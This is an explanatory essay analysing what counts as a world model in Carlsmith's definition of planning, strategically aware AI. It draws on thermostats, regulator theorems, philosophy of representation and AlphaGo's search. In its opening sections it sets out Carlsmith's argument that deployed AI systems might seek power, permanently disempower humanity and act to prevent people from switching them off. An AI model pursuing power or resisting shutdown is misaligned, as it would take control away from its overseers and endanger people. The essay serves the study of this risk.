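# What counts as a model of the world in the APS definition of planning AI

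## What the APS definition says and three ways to read it

An APS system is an AI system with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith introduced the term in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to identify the systems covered by an argument about existential risk (a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential). By definition, an APS system plans "on the basis of models of the world". Engineers and philosophers use "model of the world", or "world model", for very different things. Some mean a simulator that a program runs before it acts. Others would accept a single quantity inside a device, as long as it rises and falls with something outside. Carlsmith does not choose between these uses, but the choice affects which systems count as planners and therefore which systems the argument covers.

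Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, and the second is that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them. The third is that it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems meet situations in which they do seek power in these ways, and cause great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars in total). The fifth is that some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than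 10% in May 2022.

The step from planning to power-seeking relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of objectives give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Philosophers still dispute whether the claim is strong enough to support that step. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of its leading defences shows that it is. But the claim could only apply to a system that in some way takes account of how power would help it achieve its objectives. Carlsmith included planning and awareness in the definition to pick out such systems.

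A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. A collection of smaller systems working together can qualify. This property doesn't require models of the world, but the other two do. An APS system uses models to plan, and those models represent what gaining or keeping power would cause.

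### Planning and the close-enough standard

Carlsmith explains agentic planning with ordinary human examples: planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it, and designing a component of a particle collider. He prefers the word "planning" to "agency" partly because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house at some temperature, but would hesitate to say that it is planning to.

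On the usual picture, such thinking has two parts. In (a), the traveller uses a model that "represents causal relationships between actions/outputs/policies and outcomes", such as that the morning flight arrives by noon and the drive takes most of a week. In (b), she selects an action whose outcome rates highly by her criteria, which may be complicated (price, comfort, a dislike of early mornings). Separating the two helps an observer explain behaviour. If the traveller turns up at the wrong airport, we can ask whether she wanted to be there or was mistaken about where the flight left from, and what we expect her to do next depends on the answer. Some computer programs carry out (a) and (b) literally, by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring the results, or by working backwards from a desired end state.

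Carlsmith intends a less literal reading. He notes that people dispute whether even humans "actually" do (a) and (b). For his purposes, it is enough that humans do something similar enough that assuming they do (a) and (b) yields good predictions, at least sometimes. He applies the same test to machines and declines to impose "specific constraints on the cognitive algorithms or forms of representation" involved. Under this close-enough standard, a system counts as planning with a model if treating it that way yields the right predictions of its behaviour. Differences from a true planner that never affect those predictions do not matter. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), called this "a very broad definition" and pointed out that a system need not be a literal planning algorithm to meet it.

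Carlsmith does not specify the range of situations in which the predictions must be correct. Suppose a navigation program has practised ten thousand journeys and stored the best next turn for every point on each. We can predict its turns on those journeys well by treating it as a planner. But if a road it has always used is closed, the prediction that it will take the next-best route may fail, because the program has stored nothing about journeys it never practised. The third premise of the argument concerns any input a system would encounter once deployed, so the predictions should presumably hold at least that far. If they must, a large store of learned responses may not be enough to meet the definition.

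Some human behaviour doesn't meet the standard either. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex, more like a simple "if-then" than a plan. But Carlsmith warns against relying on this contrast. All complex cognition consists of many simpler steps, so finding if-thens underneath a behaviour does not show that it is unlike travel planning. The similarity is a matter of degree and depends on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

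He also lists what he is not assuming. An agentic planner need not have an explicit objective function, maximise expected utility, or plan in all circumstances. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. It may only be able to answer questions. It may also be hard to tell whether a given system is planning, so a system could have the right sort of model without anyone being able to find it. More surprisingly, the plans need not concern the external environment at all. A system that plans how to distribute its own cognitive resources over a task can qualify. So the "world" in "models of the world" can be a Go board or even the inside of the system, though strategic awareness does require a model of the world at large.

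### Which systems count

Carlsmith sorts a number of examples, as follows.

| System | Agentic planner? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo (programs that play board games and, in MuZero's case, Atari games) | Yes | They use a model of the game to plan moves; MuZero learns its model |
| Various self-driving cars | Yes, on his understanding in 2021 | They plan routes on a map and predict behaviour on the road over short periods |
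| Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills, robots twitching at random | No | They do nothing close enough to planning, with a model, for the outcomes they cause |
| AlphaStar (a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft) | Unclear | It carries out flexible strategies over long periods, perhaps without representing their long-term consequences |
| Language models like GPT-3 | Unclear | Such a model might plan while generating text, and the text need not reveal whether it does |
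| Many animals | Unclear | The extent of their world-modelling and planning is uncertain |
| A system that merely generates plans | No | It does not generate them in order to promote objectives of its own |

The researcher Katja Grace often uses forest fires as an example because a fire brings about a certain type of outcome fairly robustly and so meets many proposed definitions of agency.

The clear cases do little to settle what "model" means. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero all simulate sequences of moves before choosing a move, so they would pass almost any test, and the fires and bottle caps rule out only very weak tests. AlphaStar would be more informative, since it plays long games well with no built-in search through future moves, but Carlsmith is unsure how close it comes to "explicitly representing" the long-run results of its moves and choosing moves on that basis. The word "explicitly"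 is odd, because a page earlier he declined to constrain the form of representation. It suggests that he was looking for more than behaviour that happens to work well in the long run.

A system has strategic awareness if its models are broad and informed enough to represent, "with reasonable accuracy", what would follow from getting or keeping various forms of power over people and the real world. As a loose test, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could do about as well as a person at answering certain questions about itself, such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" or what would follow if it tried to prevent people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails because its models cover only the Go board. He thinks self-driving cars fail too, although he had not looked into them closely, because a road map and short-term traffic predictions don't cover the effects of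 gaining power. In 2021 he judged that existing AI systems did not plan, lacked strategic awareness, or both. His view had changed by 2025, when he wrote in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that AI agents already planned and acted on their plans, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to judge whether their plans would extend to seizing power.

Twelve outside reviewers of the 2021 report let their comments be published, and four of them were uneasy about these definitions. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much a strategically aware system has to be aware of. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wanted a more precise definition of strategic awareness. An anonymous academic computer scientist was hesitant about the definition of APS systems as a whole. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, raised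 the most basic question, which was what exactly follows if a system does or does not engage in planning. He was answering *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked.

These doubts also matter for interpreting the reviewers' probabilities for the first premise, that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. The probabilities ranged from 10% (the philosopher David Wallace) to more than 99% (the anonymous computer scientist). Much of that gap probably reflects different views about the pace of progress, but two people who agreed about the pace could still give very different answers if they disagreed about what an APS system is.

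### Three readings

Some notation helps to separate the possible meanings of "model". Let $s$ be the state of the environment and $a$ an action the system might take. The system's *policy*, $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ that it takes action $a$ after a history of observations $h$. A *transition model*, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$ if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy describes the system rather than its environment, so someone who knew only the policy could predict what the system would do but not, at least not directly, what would happen as a result.

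A delivery robot might be at a corridor junction where left leads to its charger and right leads to stairs.

On the **action-outcome reading**, a world model is any representation, explicit or not, of which actions lead to which outcomes. The robot has one if it stores "left, charger; right, stairs", which amounts to knowing $T$ for two actions in one state. This is the most natural way to read part (a) of Carlsmith's account, which is about causal relationships between actions and outcomes. The reading includes implicit representations because Carlsmith declines to constrain the form a representation takes, but this makes it hard to say what the reading excludes. Suppose the robot stores only the rule "at the junction, turn left". This rule is a policy and doesn't mention a charger. Yet the robot may have learned it because left leads to the charger, and someone generous about implicit representation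 could say that the rule encodes this fact. A stricter critic would reply that the fact explains why the robot has the rule but isn't represented in it. Watching the robot at the junction won't settle the dispute, since it turns left either way.

On the **queryable-model reading**, a world model is a predictive state that the system can query for the outcome of an action, including one it has not tried. The robot has a world model if it carries a floor plan and a way of working out where any route would end, even a route it has never driven. The system has an estimate $\hat T(s' \mid s, a)$ that it can evaluate before it acts, for whatever state and action it supplies. It can also chain predictions, using $s_0$ and $a_0$ to predict $s_1$, then $s_1$ and $a_1$ to predict $s_2$, and so on for as long as the predictions stay good enough to be useful.

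Carlsmith's "what would happen if" questions suggest this second, more demanding kind of model. A system that has never tried to stop humans from turning it off has no experience of the result. It might have read about such attempts, but to say what would happen in its own case, it must combine that knowledge into a prediction. Carlsmith's later wording in the 2025 essay also suggests this kind of model. He describes agentic planning as a capacity for "searching over plans for achieving outcomes", and it is hard to see how a system could search usefully among untried plans without some way to predict their results.

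However, Carlsmith offers the "what would happen if" test only for strategic awareness, and calls it broad and loose even there. When Garfinkel described planning as running internal simulations, Carlsmith replied on Open Philanthropy's form that this was "somewhat more specific than I'd have in mind". So the text does not require a queryable model for planning itself. It may still require one for an APS system, which must also be strategically aware. A robot could then plan its deliveries with a short list of actions and outcomes, but lack strategic awareness because it could not use the list to answer questions about anything else.

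The **tracking reading** is much weaker. On this reading, a world model is any internal state that systematically carries information about the environment. If a variable $m$ inside the robot takes one value at the junction and another elsewhere, then $m$ is a model of the world, though a very poor one. Actions are not part of this definition. The reading comes from taking the word "model" by itself, in the sense in which the height of the mercury in a thermometer might be a model of the temperature. Carlsmith does not endorse it. It leaves out the causal relationships in part (a), and if a world model required only tracking, he would need another reason to exclude the thermostat.

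For models that are roughly accurate, each stronger reading implies the weaker ones. A system that can work out the result of any action can work out the results of a few, and a correct list of results carries information about the environment. An inaccurate model, however, can be queryable without carrying such information. For example, a robot with a floor plan of the wrong building can still look up any route and use what it finds to choose between routes, even though the plan contains no information about the corridor it is in. Carlsmith requires reasonable accuracy only for strategic awareness, so on his account a planner with false beliefs is presumably still a planner.

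### Having a model and using it

Carlsmith requires the robot to use its model as well as have one. In part (a), the agent uses its model to select actions. He adds that a GPT-3-like system with suitably sophisticated models would still have to use them in generating plans to qualify as strategically aware. I will call the requirement that the model help select the system's actions the use condition.

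The simplest textbook planner, looking one step ahead, shows where the model enters. It chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s'),$$

where $U(s')$ is a score for how good the state $s'$ is by the planner's criteria. Carlsmith does not insist on anything as tidy as this, but the formula suggests a test. Change $\hat T$, leave everything else alone, and see whether the choice changes. If an engineer edits the robot's floor plan so that the charger appears on the right, a robot that uses the plan will turn right at the junction (and fall down the stairs). A robot that turns left regardless has a floor plan but is not using it to choose its turn.

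The use condition is why the table excludes systems that merely generate plans. Carlsmith's example is a GPT-3-like system that receives the opening words of "a statement of an excellent business plan" and continues the text. Even if the plan is good, the system does not count as an agentic planner unless it writes the plan in order to promote its own objectives. Carlsmith resisted a shorter definition for the same reason. Garfinkel had proposed, in answering Open Philanthropy, that an APS system is one that can accurately foresee which of its actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. An oracle-like system that can generate plans but does not use that ability to pursue any objective would satisfy Garfinkel's definition, and Carlsmith wanted to exclude such systems.

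Carlsmith's later post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) turns the distinction into two separate conditions, that a system can plan and that planning actually drives its behaviour. A language model might have the capability "somewhere in the model" and still produce its output in some other way. His 2025 essay keeps both conditions and returns to the business plan example. A language model may write a decent plan on request, Carlsmith observes, but it does not choose its words by predicting their effects and weighing those against the alternatives.

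The business plan also shows that "use" has to be read carefully. The language model's knowledge of rents, customers and loans surely affects which words it produces, so in that sense a model of the world does help to select its output. But on Carlsmith's description, the system doesn't rely on predictions about the effects of that output, such as someone reading the plan and borrowing money because of it. When Garfinkel pressed him on what matters about planning, Carlsmith answered in Open Philanthropy's form that what matters is whether a system decides what to do "by modeling the effects of its actions on the world". The use condition has to require at least that, because otherwise every language model whose knowledge shapes its sentences would meet it.

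This condition is in some tension with the close-enough standard. The condition concerns whether a system uses its model internally, while the standard concerns how well an observer can predict the system from outside. They classify systems the same way only if a system that does not use a model eventually acts differently from one that does. The robot with the edited floor plan shows at the junction whether it uses its model. A thermostat is a harder case, because someone who supposes that it wants the house at 20 degrees and knows that the boiler will warm the house can predict nearly everything it does, yet Carlsmith counts it among the things that do not plan.

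## The thermostat and other simple regulators

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the air warms or cools. When the room cools below the set point, the strip closes an electrical contact and the boiler starts, and when the room is warm enough, the contact opens and the boiler stops. Carlsmith excludes thermostats from agentic planning, but the strip carries information about the room's temperature, and on the tracking reading that is enough to count as a world model.

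The standard measure of how much one state reveals about another is mutual information. For an internal state $M$ and an environment state $S$, it is

$$I(M;S)=\sum_{m,s} p(m,s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,s)}{p(m)\,p(s)}.$$

This is zero if $M$ and $S$ are statistically independent and positive otherwise. Suppose the room is above or below the set point with equal probability, and the contact is in the right position 95% of the time, whichever side the room is on. Before looking at the contact, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the room. After looking, she has a 5% chance of being wrong, which leaves

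$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

So the contact carries about $1-0.29=0.71$ bits about the room.

Almost anything carries some information about its surroundings. Trees in dry regions tend to grow wider rings in wet years, so the rings carry information about past rainfall. The heat of a fire front depends on how dry and dense the fuel is, so it carries information about the fuel. Requiring a minimum number of bits wouldn't rule out such cases. If you could tell from each ring whether its year was wet or dry with 80% accuracy, the ring would carry about 0.28 bits. A stump with 200 rings would then carry about 56 bits (assuming that the years are independent), which would give it a far bigger "model" than the thermostat has.

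Mutual information also does not capture some things we would expect to matter for a model. A thermostat with its contact wired backwards, so that it is wrong 95% of the time, still carries 0.71 bits. The measure is also symmetric, so the room carries as much information about the thermostat as the thermostat does about the room.

The use condition excludes the stump, because the pattern of old rings does not guide anything the tree does. But if "use" only means that the state influences behaviour, the condition admits both the fire and the thermostat. The heat of a fire front dries and ignites the fuel ahead, which affects where the fire goes next, and warming the thermostat's strip with a lamp stops the boiler. The condition excludes them only if the system has to use predictions about the effects of its actions, and tracking alone does not supply any.

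### The good regulator theorem

According to a well-known argument from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, a device that controls something well must have a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, presented a theorem that was supposed to show that anyone designing a good regulator must model the system it regulates. They concluded that the brain, too, must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently. People still cite the title as a founding statement about world models. Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, take it to imply that optimal regulation requires modelling the system's dynamics.

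The theorem itself is about something simpler. A system is in state $s$ with a fixed probability $p(s)$. The regulator responds with action $r$ with probability $p(r\mid s)$, and the two together determine an outcome $z=\psi(r,s)$. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

as small as possible. Low entropy means that the outcome varies little.

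Conant and Ashby first prove that all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two actions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator would not be optimal. They then keep one action for each state and drop the rest, which doesn't change the outcomes. The regulator's action is now a function of the state, $r=h(s)$. They call this regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

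A regulator can turn the heating on or leave it off in a room that is either cold or warm. If a cold room becomes comfortable when heated and a warm one is comfortable when left alone, the best rule is $h(\text{cold})=\text{on}$ and $h(\text{warm})=\text{off}$. The outcome is then always "comfortable", so its entropy is zero. This is more or less the thermostat's rule, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the room.

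A third possible action, opening all the windows in January, leaves the room freezing whatever state it was in. A device that always opens the windows also achieves zero entropy, with an even simpler rule. Its action is a constant function of the room's state, so it too is a "model" of the room. Conant and Ashby began by defining good regulation as keeping outcomes within a set of good ones, but the theorem uses only entropy, which is the same whether the room is always comfortable or always freezing.

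The title overstates the theorem in other ways too. Conant and Ashby themselves say that some optimal regulators are not models, and that these are "all unnecessarily complex". They are complex only in that they choose randomly between actions that do equally well. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond directly to $s$, as if it could see the whole state of the system. The theorem covers only which action goes with which state, not what happens inside the regulator.

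A household thermostat is also not the kind of regulator Conant and Ashby most had in mind, because it is error-controlled, meaning it acts only once the temperature has drifted. They say their theorem covers this method, but they call it "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation always remains. Their example of something better is a cow, whose skin senses cold air and triggers a response before its blood cools. A heating system with an outdoor sensor would be more like the cow, but it could still follow a fixed rule, such as turning the boiler on when there is frost outside, without representing what the boiler does.

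### When a regulator has to store a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a maths paper. He repaired the theorem in stages.

He first gives the regulator an observation $x$ instead of the full state $s$, and has it maximise expected utility. The best action then depends on $x$ only through the posterior distribution $P(S\mid x)$, the probability of each state given $x$. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same actions are optimal for both, and choosing different ones would add complexity without raising expected utility. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it computed $P(S\mid x)$, discarded $x$ and then acted.

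Because the result only concerns how a regulator behaves, a lookup table that lists the right action for each observation would satisfy it without calculating any probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post that extends the entropy version to regulators with imperfect information, states explicitly that such theorems describe a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

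Wentworth's main result does constrain the regulator's internals. The regulator now receives information in two rounds and has to store a summary, $M$, of the first round until the second arrives. Suppose a heating controller reads its sensors at noon, keeps only a summary, and receives a request in the evening. On Monday the readings imply a 60% chance that a pipe is frozen, and on Tuesday they imply 95%. If the only possible request is to guess whether the pipe is frozen, the controller can store "yes" on both days. But if it may also have to decide whether to call a plumber, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%, it has to store different summaries on the two days.

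With a rich enough set of possible requests, any two different posteriors require different actions on at least one request, so the summary must preserve the whole posterior. If the summary must also be as small as possible, it will preserve nothing else. Wentworth proves that under these conditions $M$ corresponds one-to-one with $P(S\mid x)$, though the regulator may encode the posterior in any way.

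This is a much better reason to call something a model, but the thermostat doesn't meet the conditions. It has one task, and it acts on the current temperature without needing to store anything for later. The result is also still about tracking. $M$ must record how likely each state is, but it need not record what each action would do, unless we define $S$ to include facts about how the system responds. (A 2025 theorem about general agents also starts from a variety of goals, but its conclusion is about the effects of actions.)

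### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop nearly all of these conditions by changing what it means to have a model. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model inside, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. Virgo and his colleagues prove that an observer can still interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it senses new things. A belief here is a set of states that the environment might be in, without probabilities.

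For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room whose acceptable range is 19 to 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the boiler is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the boiler off at 23 degrees and on again at 21. Once the system settles, it cycles through four situations: on at 21, on at 22, off at 23 and off at 22.

The proof requires a set of such pairs, each made up of a state of the device and a state of the environment. Every pair must be acceptable, and a system that starts in the set must stay in it. These four pairs meet both conditions. The observer then uses the set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees, and when it is off, 22 or 23. The beliefs also update properly. If the thermostat is on and the sensor reads 23, the thermostat switches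 off, and 23 is one of the temperatures paired with being off.

However, the observer could have chosen a larger set that pairs "on" with anything from 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with anything from 20 to 25. This set also has both properties, but it gives the same thermostat much vaguer beliefs, although nothing about the thermostat has changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. On their view, the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although real patterns in the system's behaviour make the interpretation possible. In the example, the fact that the boiler warms the room by one degree per step is in the observer's description of the room, not in the thermostat.

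Virgo and his co-authors also accept that a doorstop has a model. The doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and they call such models trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, because her beliefs change in complicated ways as she searches for clues and questions witnesses. Many systems lie in between, and the theorem does not define where triviality ends. If every successful regulator has a model in this sense, having one can't separate planners from doorstops. Any useful distinction would have to depend on how much the model does, a question they leave for future work.

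### The Watt governor

Philosophers of cognitive science have argued about much the same problem using a steam engine. James Watt needed to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. He attached a spindle to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that had metal balls at their ends. As the spindle turned faster, the arms swung outwards and rose, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. As it slowed, the arms fell and the valve opened. At a steady angular speed $\Omega$, arms of length $l$ (ignoring their weight, and treating the hinge as if it were on the axis) settle at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, where

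$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. So once the arms have risen and settled, their angle gives the speed exactly.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation. He thought it was misleading, though tempting, to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. His test was whether describing a system in terms of representations explains anything that we could not explain without them. Standard explanations of the governor involve spindles, arms and valves but not representations, so he thought such a description failed the test.

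Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that what matters is whether the explanation relies on one thing standing in for another, whatever words it uses. He divides the machine into three parts that work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, rotation lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. He argues that to understand why the machine keeps the speed constant, we have to see that the angle of the arms carries information about the flywheel's speed and that the valve uses this information.

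Bechtel seems right that the angle stands in for the speed in this modest sense. But that doesn't give the governor a model of the world in Carlsmith's sense. The angle adjusts the valve according to the engine's speed, and no part of the governor stands in for the fact that more steam would make the engine turn faster. The governor works because Watt knew this and built the linkage accordingly.

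William Ramsey's objection in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) applies to a wider class of cases. As Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ramsey asks for a job description, an account of what a state has to do in a system to function as a representation. He thinks that many scientists rely on a "receptor" notion, on which a state represents whatever reliably activates it. This standard is too easy to meet. Our immune systems respond reliably to infections, but we wouldn't normally say that their function is to represent infections. *Representation Re-construed*, which defends scientists' usage against Ramsey, repeats some of his more absurd cases. By the receptor standard, smoke represents fire, rusting iron represents water and oxygen, and the firing pin of a gun represents whether someone has pulled the trigger.

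Ramsey worries that the claim that thinking involves representations would become a "remarkably boring thesis" if it meant only that thinking involves states triggered by particular conditions. Similarly, if such states counted as models, "plans on the basis of models of the world" in the APS definition would mean little more than that a system's surroundings affect it and that it then does something. Some philosophers, including Robert Rupert and Mark Sprevak, think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. They may be right about brains, where a receptor is part of a much larger cognitive system, but a receptor on its own still wouldn't be a planner's model.

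### Adding conditions to tracking

One response is to require more than tracking. The philosopher Fred Dretske also required that the state have the function of carrying the information. As Bechtel describes such theories, a state has that function if a selection process explains why it is there and another part of the system uses it because of the information it carries. The state can then be wrong, since it can occur when the thing it is supposed to indicate is absent.

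Tree rings and fire fronts fail this test because nothing selected them for the information they carry. The thermostat passes because manufacturers fit the strip for the way it bends with the temperature, and the bend operates the contact. The strip can also be wrong. If a lamp is beside it in a cold room, it will bend as if the whole room were warm. This is an error even though the strip correctly indicates its own temperature, because people install thermostats to control rooms.

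Ramsey has two replies to Dretske. The first is that failing to perform a function is not the same as misrepresenting something. A gun with a jammed firing pin has malfunctioned, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. The second is that a part can be in a machine because it carries information without having the function of carrying it. Perhaps the strip's function is only to close a circuit at the right times. *Representation Re-construed* discusses both replies and answers Ramsey by restricting representation to systems that we see as organisms, with goals and behaviour of their own. This rules out guns, but whether a thermostat represents anything then depends on how willing we are to see it as an organism.

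In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea asks what relation to the environment a system exploits to perform its task. The relation can be a correlation or a correspondence between structures, as when a traveller uses distances on a map to compare distances on the ground. Either way, it must help explain the system's success. The thermostat exploits a correlation that meets this condition. Its maker designed it to keep the room at a certain temperature, and it does so from many starting points and in different weather because the bend of its metal strip correlates with the temperature.

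The thermostat does worse on structure. The strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so its positions match the order of temperatures, but the contact responds only to whether the bend passes a certain point. The Watt governor uses more of its structure, because each angle of the arms produces a different valve opening. Still, in both devices the structure that corresponds to the world is a scale of temperatures or speeds, and it includes nothing about what different actions would lead to.

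So a thermostat can pass quite serious tests for representation and still lack what a planner needs. Another group of conditions in Ward's survey comes closer to identifying what is missing. These conditions require a representation to be decouplable, which usually means that it can occur in the absence of the thing it represents. A person can think about a bagel when there isn't one in front of her, which lets her plan to buy one. The thermostat's strip bends only in response to the current temperature, so it can't represent the boiler's effect on the room before the boiler runs.

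This also helps with the thermostat, which was a problem for the close-enough standard because treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour so well. If we credit the thermostat with knowing what the boiler does, we should expect it to start the boiler before a frost or stop it early when the sun is about to come out, and it does neither. We could rescue the interpretation by supposing that it considers only the present temperature and plans only one step ahead. Our predictions would then be correct, but the rule "if cold, on; if warm, off" would give the same ones, so by van Gelder's test the talk of planning would explain nothing. Carlsmith doesn't state such a test, but he could require that treating a system as a planner predict something a simpler description misses.

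Some heating controllers would count as having a model of the world. Suppose one stores an estimate that the house warms by 1.5 degrees an hour when the boiler is on. At 5 a.m. the house is at 17 degrees, and the owner wants it at 20 by seven. The controller calculates that this will take two hours and starts the boiler immediately. If an engineer changed the stored estimate to 3 degrees an hour, it would start the boiler at six instead. This is a simple version of model predictive control, which Pang and Sayama describe as using a model of a process to predict how the controlled system will behave. The controller's model is a single number, with far less information than the stump's 56 bits, but the number describes what an action will do, and the controller uses it to decide when to act.

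## Go and chess programs with and without search

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines a neural network with tree search. It has a complete model of the game, which the search uses to simulate many possible sequences of moves and compare where they lead. An engineer can remove the model by switching off the search, and the network can still play Go. The versions with and without search have the same training and differ only in whether they simulate the game before they move.

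The clearest published comparison is for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that DeepMind (2017) trained entirely on games it played against itself.

### How the search uses the rules of Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes in a position $s$ and the last few positions. The network outputs a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move $a$, and a value between $-1$ and $1$ that estimates how likely the player to move is to win.

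The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For each move in the tree it records $P(s,a)$, the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of the positions it reached that way, $Q(s,a)$. In each simulation the program works its way down the tree, choosing at every position the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

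where $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability but few trials so far. When the program reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the position, runs the network on it, and uses the resulting value to update the averages for all the moves that led there. Then it starts again from the top. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. When it is playing as strongly as it can, it picks the move it has tried most often.

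Suppose a position has only two legal moves, $c$ is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave the first move a probability of 0.9, and the search has tried it 90 times, with an average value of 0.1. The second move has a probability of 0.1, ten trials and an average value of 0.3. The formula gives the first move about 0.20 and the second about 0.39, so the next simulation tries the second. If the averages stay the same, the search will try the second move more than 300 times in a row and end up playing it, whereas the network alone would have played the first.

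When a simulation goes from one position to the next, the program works out the new board from the rules of Go, which Silver and colleagues supplied in full, rather than from the network's output. It also uses the rules to score any simulated game that reaches the end. The rules are therefore a transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and a very simple one, because each legal move has only one possible result. They are also an especially clear case of a queryable model, because the program can apply them to any legal move in any position, whether or not anyone has ever played it, and can chain the results for as long as it has time.

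The rules do not determine how the opponent will reply, though, and a player has to know that too in order to know what will happen after a move. The search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own, but from the opponent's point of view, so in effect it predicts an opponent about as good as itself. This part of the model relies on the trained network and can be wrong.

### What the network does alone

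Without the search, the program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability, so it is only a policy in the terms used earlier. Silver and colleagues rated it at 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. That is within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. But the full AlphaGo Zero, with five seconds to search for each move, reached 5,185. If the Elo formula held over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

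Much of the network's strength also comes from the search that is now switched off. In training, the program played itself with the search on. DeepMind then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the actual results. The larger of the two training runs lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The network is therefore a bit like the navigation program that stored the best next turn for ten thousand journeys, except that it also plays well in positions that never came up in training.

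The test with the robot's floor plan also works here. Suppose an engineer changes the search's copy of the rules so that captured stones stay on the board. The full program will then simulate different positions and change some of its moves, although the network's value estimates for these odd positions may be poor. The network alone will play as before, because it doesn't use that copy of the rules. The engineer would have to retrain it to change its play.

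So the full program has a model and uses it. On the action-outcome reading, the dispute over whether the network alone has a model is the same as the dispute over whether the rule "at the junction, turn left" encodes the charger's location.

### Garfinkel and Carlsmith on what planning is

Garfinkel used AlphaGo to explain his idea of planning when he answered Open Philanthropy's questions about Carlsmith's report. He drew on Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Improving a system's policy takes evidence about how different policies would perform, which the system can get by trying things in the real world or from a simulation that predicts what would happen. For Garfinkel, planning is roughly updating a policy using a simulation that is in some sense internal to the system. He counted AlphaGo's search as planning, but thought Dactyl,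 a robot hand that practised with a Rubik's cube in a simulator, was learning rather than planning because its simulator felt external.

On this view, no particular behaviour requires planning. A system with enough real experience could learn any policy a planner could work out. For example, a chess program could learn to protect its queen just by playing many games. Garfinkel thought a version of AlphaGo without planning could match the standard one with enough experience, though this would be far less efficient.

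He also doubted that a feedforward network with fixed weights, in which information passes through the layers once from input to output, could plan at all, however large it was or however long it was trained. He proposed that a system can plan only if it can get better at some tasks without learning from real experience. For example, if he had to run several errands immediately, he might take an inefficient route, but with some time to plan he would probably find a better one. A feedforward network can't do this, since it improves only when training changes its weights. Networks that carry information from one step to the next might be able to, because they can run for more steps. He thought the most relevant evidence would be that some models do dramatically better when they have more "time to think".

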